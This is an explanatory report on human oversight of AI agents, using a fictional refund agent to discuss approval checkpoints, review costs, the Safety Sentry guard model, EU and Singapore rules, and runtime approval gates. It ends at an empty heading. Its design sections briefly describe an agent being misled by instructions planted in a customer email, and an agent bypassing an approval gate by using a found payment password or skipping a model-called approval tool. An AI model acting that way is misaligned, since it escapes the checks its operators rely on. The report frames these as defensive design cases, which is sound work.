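# Human-in-the-loop services for AI agents: expert validation, approvals, feedback and shared workspaces

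## What a person does in an AI agent's work

Human-in-the-loop services bring people into the work of AI agents. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools, such as a search engine. It reads each result and chooses what to do next until it finishes or needs help. People approve an agent's actions, answer its questions, check its output, work beside it on the same material and supply judgements that developers use to improve it. Some services provide only the software that passes an agent's request to a person and returns the answer. Others also supply the people, including professionals such as doctors.

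People are involved because an agent takes actions. If it misreads a question, it can send money or delete a file before anyone notices, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer.

### One refund case

In this example, an online retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. The retailer and all its figures are fictional. A customer sends a request, a message saying that a coffee grinder arrived cracked and asking for the money back. The agent drafts a plan to find the order, read the returns policy, work out the amount, pay it, and write to the customer.

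The agent then makes a series of tool calls, each of which asks software to perform one action. The first looks up the order in the database and shows that the grinder was half of a discounted set, so the agent has to work out what half the set is worth. The next call fetches the returns policy. Another refunds the customer's card through the payment system, and the last emails the customer. The case is then closed.

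*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the environment it runs in, and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the runtime that supplies constraints and control points. The harness is probably the most important part for human control. The model only generates a payment request, and other software carries it out, so the retailer can put a rule between the two that holds the payment until a person approves it.

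The agent handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 4% of them, or 40, wrong. Each error costs the retailer $150, for a total of $6,000 a day. Reviewing a case takes a person 3 minutes and costs $2, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see (their catch rate). Reviewing every case would take 50 hours and cost $2,000 a day. The retailer also has a risk score that estimates how likely each case is to be wrong. It can use the score to flag 200 cases that contain 28 of the 40 errors. The other 12 errors are among the 800 unflagged cases.

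### Where a person can enter

A checkpoint is a point in the agent's work where a person must or may step in. The refund case could have at least four.

**Before an action.** Once the agent has prepared the payment, the harness holds it and sends someone an approval request, which asks that person to allow, change or refuse one proposed action. In Anthropic's own products, users can let each kind of action run freely, require approval for it or block it. For example, an agent may be free to read a calendar but have to ask before it sends an invitation. A person can also approve the whole plan at the outset, which avoids a series of requests that they may soon stop reading (approval fatigue). However, they then approve it without knowing what the agent will find later. In the grinder example, anyone who approved the plan before the agent looked up the order approved a refund for a grinder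 without knowing about the set.

**During the task.** If the policy has no rule for half a set, the agent can guess or stop and ask. In a similar example from Anthropic, Claude is submitting travel receipts, runs into a limit on hotel costs and pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. A person can also step in without being asked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes arrangements in which someone reviews and steers the agent throughout, so they can add context and preferences as well as fix errors.

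Before the output goes out, a reviewer reads the finished decision and the email to the customer. How useful this check is depends on the order of the agent's tool calls. If the payment has already gone through, the reviewer can still improve the email, but to correct an overpayment the retailer has to ask the customer for money back. It therefore makes sense to have the agent prepare everything first and make the payment only after the review.

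A person can also review a sample of closed cases for mistakes. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors do this with records of students' conversations with an AI system, and give structured feedback on its answers. The review comes too late to correct the refunds in the sample, but it may show that the agent keeps mispricing sets, and the retailer can then rewrite the instructions.

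Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish checks made before the fact from those made after it by whether a person can still intervene before the output takes effect, however much time has passed. If a retailer holds a day's refunds until a clerk reviews them the next morning, the clerk is still checking before the fact.

### Five roles

| Role | What the person contributes | In the refund case |
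|---|---|---|
| Approver | Allows, changes or refuses a proposed action | Releases the payment, or lowers the amount first |
| Answerer of questions | Supplies a fact, preference or decision that the agent lacks | Tells the agent how to price half a set |
| Expert validator | Judges the output as someone qualified to do the work themselves | An experienced refunds clerk works through the case and confirms or corrects it |
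| Co-worker | Shares the task and its materials with the agent, and takes over parts of it | Phones the customer while the agent assembles the records |
| Source of feedback | Gives ratings, corrections or labels that developers use to improve the agent | Marks a closed case as wrong and records the right amount |

Approvers and expert validators are easy to confuse because both may press the same button, but an approver needs authority and a validator needs competence. For example, a shift manager may be authorized to release a payment without knowing how the retailer prices half a set, while the clerk who knows may not be authorized to release it.

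The answerer's role is limited in a different way, because the agent has to start the exchange. An agent that misprices the set without noticing won't ask about it. Even good answers don't fix whichever of the 40 daily errors the agent makes with confidence.

One person often fills several roles at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent pursues their own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and trying to foresee consequences. They recommend that whoever oversees the work should not gain from its approval. A refunds clerk with an hourly target for closed cases, for example, would not meet that condition. Where nobody else can do the job, Baum and Laux suggest adding a second, independent person to look at patterns across many cases, because the person handling each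 case has lost some critical distance.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person before it proceeds. With a human on the loop, it proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it proceeds and nobody can intervene.

Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the reviewer is away, refunds wait for their return when they are in the loop, but when they are on the loop, each refund goes out after ten minutes unless someone objects. Baum and Laux also count as "on the loop" anyone who reviews past cases to correct future ones, or who sets limits in advance, such as a cap on refunds, and revises them based on results. They expect setting limits in advance to hold up better than the other forms of control as agents become faster and more numerous.

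The right arrangement depends partly on time. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop for discrete actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and a human on the loop where people may decide too slowly. Having no human in the loop suits places where regular contact with an operator is impossible. A refund can wait an hour, so speed does not rule out approval for the retailer, though the 50 hours of daily review might.

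The labels apply to decisions more than to whole systems. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human in the loop" for a setup where agents take most routine decisions and people handle exceptions, high-risk cases and matters of judgement. If the retailer sent its 200 flagged cases to reviewers and let the other 800 through, its setup would fit that description, but by the lunch test only the 200 flagged cases would have a human in the loop.

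Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is a necessary step in the process, but Baum and Laux say this doesn't make them an overseer, and they think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on autonomous weapons, similarly counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is very limited.

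*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) favours dropping the "human in the loop" metaphor. It argues that a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machinery, but most AI decision systems have no such return path, so the phrase gives unjustified reassurance. This objection seems weaker for agents, which act, read the result and act again. But the paper also objects that the phrase hides what the person can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in makes any difference, and this applies equally to agents.

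### Three lines of practice

Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop to three older fields, each with a different role for the person: aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

In aviation and industrial plants, operators are expected to watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is so hard. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Even motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.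 Bainbridge's deepest worry also applies directly to AI agents. Designers install the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

In weapons, the person authorises the use of force, and someone has to be answerable for it. The three loop categories in the Human Rights Watch report come from the debate over autonomous weapons: a robot that can use force only on a human command, one that a human can override, and one that acts with no human input. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser requirement than a human command for every shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop"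 to the department's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones.

The division of work between people and AI is changing. In targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees AI that initiates actions while humans monitor, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

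In machine learning, people label large amounts of data for a model to learn from, or correct the model as it learns. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the example of marking an email as spam, which makes the user one of many humans in the loop of a learning system. Any single label has little effect, and nobody expects the person to prevent a disaster. Wilson and colleagues accept that this process is a loop, but point out that its designers did not build it to provide oversight.

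When a clerk clicks an agent's approval button for the grinder refund, the retailer may be relying on that click for all three purposes, as a check for mistakes, as authorisation for the payment and as feedback to developers that the agent did well. If the clerk approves a wrong amount without checking it, the payment goes out under the clerk's name and may later be used in training as an example of good work.

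Having a person review an agent's work therefore guarantees little. If people reviewed all 1,000 of the retailer's cases, 960 would already be right. Reviewers would catch 24 of the 40 errors and miss 16, so their judgement would change the outcome in only 24 cases. This generously assumes that they never stop a correct refund. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse where the AI was the stronger party and better where it was not. The design question for the refund system is which cases, and which steps within them, human judgement would improve.

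## Choosing which cases go to a person

The retailer can make much of this choice before the agent handles any refunds, by listing what the agent can do and working out how bad a mistake in each action would be. The rest depends on the individual case, so the retailer also needs rules that pick out particular refunds while the agent is working.

### Grading the agent's actions

The list should include every tool the agent can call, even those nobody expects it to use much. The retailer then grades each action on five properties. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action, and how much that would cost. Reach is the number of people or records it affects. The value at stake is how much a mistake could cost. Novelty is how much the case differs from those the agent has handled before, and uncertainty is how likely the agent is to be wrong.

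In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, proposes a similar list for banks: customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. Pan says a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgement, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not.

Suppose the refund agent can also email everyone who bought a product. The grades might look like this:

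| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Value at stake | Novelty and uncertainty | Starting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | One customer | None directly | Low | Run freely |
| Refund a card | Retailer must ask for the money back | One customer | The amount paid | Low for a whole item, high for half a set | Depends on the case |
| Email one customer | A second email can correct it | One customer | Small, unless it promises money | Varies | Send once the refund is settled |
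| Email every buyer | Nobody can recall it | Thousands | Large | High, because it is rare | Always wait for approval |

An action's grade also depends on what the agent can do next. Looking up an order is harmless on its own, but an agent that can also send email could send the order details to the wrong customer.

Grading by type of action is a reasonable start but too coarse to use alone. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a safety check that labels both writing to a scratch file and deleting every user's files "unsafe". Such pointless warnings add to approval fatigue. In the refund table, "refund a card" is also too broad because it covers both a simple return and the half-set that the agent may misprice.

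### Triggers for review

A trigger is a condition that escalates a case, meaning it sends the case to a person. The most obvious trigger is low confidence, when the agent or a separate risk score indicates that the agent is likely to be wrong. The retailer's 200 flagged cases come from this kind of trigger. It works only if the risk score is high when the agent is wrong, but 12 of the 40 daily errors are in cases scored as safe.

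Some subjects, such as injuries, threats of legal action and accusations of fraud, should go to a person whatever the score. If a customer writes that the cracked grinder cut their hand, the refund may be easy to calculate, but the $150 average is a poor estimate of what a bad reply could cost.

A breach of permissions is easier to detect, because ordinary software can compare the proposed action with a fixed rule. For example, the agent might try to refund a card other than the one used for the purchase. Sometimes the software should block the action without asking anyone, since a hurried reviewer could approve it by mistake.

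A value limit sends every refund above a set amount to a person. It is simple to explain and audit, but the retailer should apply it to each customer's total refunds, or several small refunds could add up to a large amount that nobody reviews.

The last trigger is a random sample of the cases that no other trigger selected. If the retailer reviewed 40 of its 800 unflagged cases each day, the reviews would cost $80 a day. The sample would contain 0.6 errors on average, and reviewers would catch about one every three days, preventing $54 of losses a day. This is less than the reviews cost, but the retailer can use the sample to check whether the unflagged cases are still as safe as it thinks.

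Chen and colleagues list more specific reasons to ask a person, most of which need no confidence score. In refund terms, they would include:

- a payment with no amount
- a claim that a manager has already agreed to the refund
- a single large payment that the retailer cannot easily recover
- a request that matches two different orders
- an assumption that the returned item has arrived, when the agent has not checked

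### When a review pays for itself

For cases that no fixed rule settles, the retailer can compare the cost of reviewing with the cost of not reviewing. Let *p* be the chance that a case is wrong, *L* the loss if the error goes through, *c* the catch rate and *r* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the retailer pays *r* and still loses money on the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* on average. Reviewing is cheaper when

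*r* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* < *p* × *L*, which simplifies to *p* × *c* × *L* > *r*.

At a catch rate of 60%, a loss of $150 and a cost of $2, a review pays when *p* is above 2 ÷ (0.6 × 150), or 2.2%. The average refund has a 4% chance of being wrong, so reviewing every refund saves money. Each day, reviewers catch 24 errors worth $3,600 and cost $2,000, for a net gain of $1,600.

But the average combines two groups. The flagged cases are wrong 14% of the time, while the unflagged ones are wrong 1.5% of the time, which is below the threshold. If the retailer reviews only the flagged cases, it spends $400 to catch 16.8 errors and prevent $2,520 in losses, a net gain of $2,120. Reviewing the other 800 cases would cost $1,600 and prevent only $1,080 in losses.

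These results depend heavily on the catch rate. The table shows the same calculation with a catch rate of 13.6%, a figure that appears again in the discussion of how to design approval requests.

| | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error above which a review pays | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| Net result of reviewing all 1,000 cases | $1,600 gain | $1,184 loss |
| Net result of reviewing the 200 flagged cases | $2,120 gain | $171 gain |

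Reviewing every case breaks even at a catch rate of 33%, and reviewing only the flagged cases breaks even at 9.5%. A retailer that doesn't know its catch rate therefore can't tell whether full review is making or losing money, but reviewing only the flagged cases is fairly unlikely to lose money.

By the same rule, an unflagged refund with a 1.5% chance of error is worth reviewing if a mistake would cost more than $2 ÷ (0.015 × 0.6), or about $222.

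The rule leaves out several things. Selective review lets through 23.2 errors a day, against 16 under full review, so it is better only if $150 covers all the harm, including harm to customers. *L* should also include only losses that the review can still prevent, which makes it smaller once the money has gone out. Reviewers also stop some correct refunds, and each percentage point on their false alarm rate would hold up 9.6 of these a day under full review but only 1.7 under selective review. The rule also treats the catch rate as fixed, although tired reviewers with a long queue will probably catch less. All of these except the extra missed errors favour a shorter queue.

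### What review costs in practice

There is little public evidence on how much human review costs for real agents. One circulating figure, which Pan attributes to the consultancy McKinsey, is that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent.

The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which applies it to "an agent performing a customer service task in banking". Charges for the text the model reads and writes are often another 20 to 25%. The article doesn't say how many banks or agents the numbers come from, or how McKinsey calculated them. The numbers also leave out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. It seems best to treat the figure as a consultancy's rule of thumb for one kind of work. McKinsey says that text charges are significant for tasks such as writing code,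 and that predictable work with few compliance needs may require less oversight.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that banks review too much. To judge that, a bank needs to know both the cost of review and the losses it prevents. The retailer's $400 of selective review could easily be its agent's largest variable cost, and it would still prevent $2,520 of losses.

McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers, which is close to the retailer's 20%. McKinsey advises companies to redesign the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. For the retailer, a written rule for pricing half a set might save more than a better way of choosing which half-sets to review.

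### The reject option and learning to defer

The cost rule is a version of the reject option, which the engineer C. K. Chow studied in work published in 1957 and 1970. Chow considered a machine that read printed characters and could decline to identify one. If declining has a fixed cost and a wrong answer has a larger one, the best policy is to decline whenever the chance of error exceeds the ratio of the first cost to the second. For the retailer, that ratio is $2 to $150, so the threshold would be 1.3%.

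That threshold is lower than 2.2% because it assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss 40% of errors, some cases that meet the threshold are not worth handing to a person.

Learning to defer, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel developed in 2018, also accounts for people judging some cases better than others. The developer trains the system on both people's past decisions and the right answers, so that it hands over the cases where a person is likely to do better. In the cost rule, this means using a separate catch rate for each kind of case. Suppose the retailer's clerks are good at spotting duplicate claims but don't know how to price half a set either. The risk score may flag both, but only the duplicates are worth sending to those clerks. For the half-sets, the retailer needs someone on staff who knows the pricing.

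But the retailer needs enough past human decisions of each kind to estimate these rates, and the estimates go out of date when the staff change.

Both methods also need a believable value for *p*. If a score is calibrated, then, for example, about 10% of the cases it rates as 10% likely to be wrong are wrong. A score can rank cases correctly and still be badly calibrated. If the retailer's score reported a tenth of the true risk, the flagged group would appear to have a 1.4% chance of error. That is below the 2.2% threshold, so the retailer would review nothing and give up $2,120 a day. If the score doubled every risk, the unflagged group would appear to have a 3% chance of error, and the retailer would waste $520 a day reviewing it.

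These mistakes are fairly easy to fix, because the retailer can check a sample of cases at each score and correct the numbers. A score that ranks cases badly is a worse problem. If the score were no better than chance, the 200 cases picked for review would contain 8 errors instead of 28, and reviewing them would gain only $320 a day. Changing the threshold would not recover the difference. This kind of failure happens when the score relies on the agent's own confidence and the agent misreads a policy with complete confidence.

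### Safety Sentry

Safety Sentry, by Chen and colleagues, is a recent attempt to make these choices one action at a time. It is a guard model, a separate model that inspects each action an agent proposes before other software carries it out. Most guard models label an action safe or unsafe, but Safety Sentry chooses between executing it, asking a person and refusing it, so doubtful actions can be handled differently from plainly harmful ones. Because the guard is separate, it can also stop an agent that would not have asked a person itself.

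Chen and colleagues trained the guard on actions that agents had taken in working copies of business software, including a password manager, a ticketing system and a medical records system, and on examples from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each action using a list of fourteen triggers, and the researchers settled disagreements. They also checked the whole test set, with 92% agreement. The guard takes as input the user's task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and sometimes a note on the user's attitude to risk.

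The model assigns a probability to each of three answers: "execute", "ask" and "refuse". If "refuse" is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask". It executes the action if the result reaches a threshold, and asks if it doesn't. An operator can raise the threshold to get more questions or lower it to get fewer, without retraining the model or weakening its refusals. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for the ticketing system. These numbers measure the model's preference between executing and asking, not the chance of error, so an operator can't use them directly in the cost rule.

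On 1,436 test actions, the results were:

| | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice overall | 91.0% | 72.7% |
| Harmful actions refused | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Asked when it should have executed | 5.1% | 13.5% |
| Executed when it should have asked | 5.0% | 14.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the 18 models that Chen and colleagues compared with their own, Safety Sentry. But Safety Sentry was trained on 7,767 examples labeled from the same list of triggers, and the other models were not. Its lead probably reflects the benefit of training a guard on a particular policy more than the larger models' ability to judge risk. On an email service that Safety Sentry had not seen in training, its lead shrank to 4.6 percentage points (85.4% against 80.8%), and it sent a person 16.5% of the actions it should have executed.

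The 5% rate for failing to ask also looks fragile. When Chen and colleagues retrained the model in two ways for a side experiment, both versions failed to ask in about 16% of the cases where they should have. In another test, the rate was 14.7% with the agent setup that had produced the training data and between 5.5% and 7.8% with three others. An operator would be wise to plan for the higher figures.

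Perhaps the most useful result is that Safety Sentry can adapt to individual users. The researchers built pairs of cases in which a note about the user changed the right answer, for instance because a cautious user wanted to confirm every irreversible step. Adding the note lowered Safety Sentry's accuracy from 88.4% to 87.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 72.5% to 56.5%. In a separate test, contradictory or outdated notes lowered Safety Sentry's accuracy to 81%.

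Even a low rate of needless questions can produce many of them. The grinder refund took four tool calls. If all 1,000 daily cases also took four and nearly all the calls were fine, a 5% rate would mean about 200 needless questions a day, as many as the whole flagged queue. The true number might be lower, since half of those calls only read information. This burden is hard to estimate from the test set, because the guard should ask or refuse for about 62% of its actions. The study also didn't measure whether the people who received the questions would have answered them well, so an operator can't use it to choose a catch rate.

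### Legal duties of human oversight

The law sometimes requires human involvement where the cost rule would not. The main European provisions differ in whether they apply to a system or to each decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. A refund agent would probably fall outside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

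- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 therefore doesn't generally require a person to approve every case, and selective review could satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if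 their mistakes were independent, but fewer if the same blurry image misled them both.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough, as an open problem. A company could give its reviewers training, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and still not know whether they catch any errors.

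These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

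Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

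Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. So review by a shift manager who can release a payment but can't judge whether it should be released would not be enough.

A risk score cannot determine which decisions Article 22 covers. A lender might send only its uncertain applications to a person and refuse the rest automatically. Each of those refusals is still a solely automated decision, however accurate it is, so the lender needs one of the exceptions to make it. A refund for a coffee grinder is unlikely to be significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

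The European Commission has proposed an amendment that could change the scope of Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that it would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, appears to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026).

Singapore has more specific guidance for financial agents, but none of it is binding on this point yet. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It places a check between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Fintech News Singapore, the check covers the agent's identity, its authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds. It then approves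 the action, rejects it, sends it to a person or lets it proceed with a flag for monitoring. Safety Sentry lacks that last option, which would suit actions that are worth knowing about but not worth delaying. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

MAS sets out its expectations in separate guidelines on AI risk, issued on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, and include human oversight among the controls that institutions should apply in proportion to risk, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The guidelines take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that the second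 phase covers strict human control and the skilled staff to exercise it, and that credit and insurance decisions will need tighter controls than drafting emails.

An earlier draft was more explicit about reviewers. According to a summary by the legal news service Mondaq, oversight should account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and institutions should document when people intervene. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents.

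## Pausing the agent and acting on the answer

Asking a person to approve a refund is useful only if the payment waits for their answer, which may take a minute or several days. The software that runs the agent has to save the state of the case for that long and then, if the refund is approved, make the payment exactly once.

### One refund, step by step

In the cracked grinder case, the agent works out a price for half the set and proposes a tool call that would refund $45 to the customer's card. The runtime, the part of the harness that carries out tool calls, checks the call against the approval rules before running it. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), describes the same order. The toolkit checks the rule just before a call runs, and if the call needs approval and nobody has decided yet, the toolkit does not run it.

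The runtime then saves the agent's state, which includes the conversation so far, the results of earlier calls and the exact call that is pending. After that it can shut the agent down, so a long wait uses very little computing power. Saved state often contains customer details, and OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of it unless they intend to store them.

Next, the runtime sends the request to a named person who has the authority to release the payment. That person can approve the call, edit it, reject it or ask a question. In outline, the whole process looks like this:

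```
when the agent proposes a call:
    if no rule requires approval, run the call and finish
    request = {id, exact call, fingerprint, approver, expiry,
               status: "waiting"}
    save the request and the agent's state
    notify the approver and shut the agent down

when an answer arrives:
    load the request and the agent's state
    refuse unless the sender is the approver, the status is
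        "waiting" and the expiry time has not passed
    if the answer is "reject" or "ask":
        close the request
        resume the agent with the reason or question
    if the answer is "edit":
        check the new call against the fixed rules
        save the new call and its fingerprint, then treat as "approve"
    if the answer is "approve":
        refuse unless the fingerprint shown matches the one saved
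        re-read the order; if it has changed, send a new request
        change status from "waiting" to "approved" (works only once)
        run the saved call, using the request id as idempotency key
        set status to "done" and resume the agent with the result
```

The fingerprint is a short code that the runtime computes from the tool's name and every detail of the call, so it changes if any of them changes. The change from "waiting" to "approved" has to be a single database operation, so that if the clerk clicks twice, only the first click has any effect.

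An idempotency key is a label that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying again. useworkflow.dev's *Idempotency* recommends one for payments and emails. Suppose the server crashes after sending the $45 but before recording it. When the software restarts, it has no record of whether the customer was paid, but it can safely repeat the request with the same key.

Few frameworks give the reviewer a separate option for asking a question, alongside approving or rejecting. In OpenAI's toolkit, the clerk could ask one by rejecting the call with the message "How did you price half the set?" The agent would then answer the question and propose the refund again.

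### Why the gate sits outside the model

The retailer could instead write "always ask before paying a refund" in the agent's instructions. This would probably work most of the time, but the model reads its instructions alongside customers' emails and tool results, which can mislead it. A customer might write that a manager has already approved the refund and that the agent should pay at once.

Amazon Web Services' *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* warns that an agent will follow instructions in the data it retrieves. That may overstate how easily current models are fooled, but the retailer needs a gate that works when they are. If the gate is in the runtime, a fooled model can still propose a bad refund, but the gate will stop it as it does every other refund.

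The same reasoning applies to deciding which calls need approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises developers not to leave this decision to a language model that reads the same untrusted content, because the content could cause it to misclassify a request as low-risk. Fixed rules should determine the outcome, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. Safety Sentry, the guard model described earlier, reads the agent's previous steps, so a retailer following this advice could let it add refunds to the review queue but not release a refund that a fixed rule has held.

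The gate also has to be the only way to pay. If the agent can run arbitrary commands and finds the payment system's password, it can send a refund without going through the runtime. The retailer should therefore give the password to the software behind the gate, not to the agent.

Developers can easily build an approval step that works only if the model calls it. AgentCore, AWS's current agent service, lets developers define an "inline function", a tool whose calls go back to the developer's own code. In AWS's example, the agent calls a function named "approve_purchase" to request a person's approval. If the agent can also buy things with another tool, it can skip the request. A safer design makes the purchase itself the inline function, so every attempt to buy something goes to code that asks a person.

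### How current systems pause

AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes two designs, using an employee's request for time off as the example. With user confirmation, the employee sees the proposed request and confirms or rejects it, and the agent carries it out if the employee confirms. With return of control, the agent hands the request to the developer's application, which shows the employee an editable form and submits the result itself. The application must therefore do its own checks, because the employee could change a 3-day request to 100 days after the agent has checked it against a balance of 5.

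AWS renamed Bedrock Agents to Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Existing customers can still use it. AgentCore's inline functions replace its return of control feature.

In three other systems, the agent's developer decides where it pauses. LangChain's LangGraph, a framework for building agents from connected steps, has a function called "interrupt" that the developer can put anywhere in a step or inside a tool. Cloudflare Workflows runs long jobs in stages, and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* shows how to add a stage that waits for approval. In OpenAI's toolkit, the developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or only when the details of the call meet a condition, such as a refund above $100.

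The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets the tool's provider decide when to pause. The provider runs a server, and the agent's application connects to it as a client. The server can request a missing detail or a confirmation from the user during a call, a feature called elicitation. It used to hold a connection open while it waited. In the version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), it instead replies "input required" and ends the exchange. The client then gets the user's answer and resends the original call with the answer attached.

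| Design | Who starts the pause | How long it can last | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock user confirmation | The agent, by choosing an action that the developer has marked | Until the session's idle limit | Nothing; they confirm or deny |
| Bedrock return of control | The agent, by choosing an action from a group that the developer has marked | Until the session's idle limit | The details of the call |
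| Cloudflare Workflows | The developer's code | 24 hours by default, 365 days at most | Whatever the developer's code accepts |
| LangGraph | The developer's code | No limit | Whatever the developer's code accepts, including the call itself |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The toolkit, when a call meets the developer's rule | No stated limit; the developer can store the run and resume it later | Nothing directly; they approve, or reject with a message |
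| MCP elicitation | The tool provider's server | Usually minutes | The form fields that the server asks for |

Cloudflare's guide gives "months or years" as the typical wait for a workflow approval, but Cloudflare's *Events and parameters* gives 365 days as the maximum for a single wait. Both are far longer than a refund needs, so the Bedrock limit could matter more. Bedrock deletes a conversation's data after it has been idle for a period the developer chooses, according to AWS's *idleSessionTtlInSeconds*. This suits a user who is still at the screen better than a clerk who will look at the request tomorrow.

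For the retailer, who answers is probably more important than how long the agent can wait. User confirmation and elicitation both normally put the question to the person using the application. In a chat with the refund agent, that person is the customer, who shouldn't approve their own refund. When the reviewer is someone else, AWS suggests its Step Functions service. A workflow pauses and issues a token, then a separate application shows the case to the reviewer and returns the token with the decision.

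With elicitation, the tool's provider also decides what to ask about. A payment company might request confirmation of large refunds but never ask about half-sets, so the retailer would still need its own approval step. LangGraph, Cloudflare Workflows and OpenAI's toolkit could all provide one. With OpenAI's, a clerk who wanted to lower the amount would have to reject the refund, explain why and wait for a new proposal.

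### When the pause goes wrong

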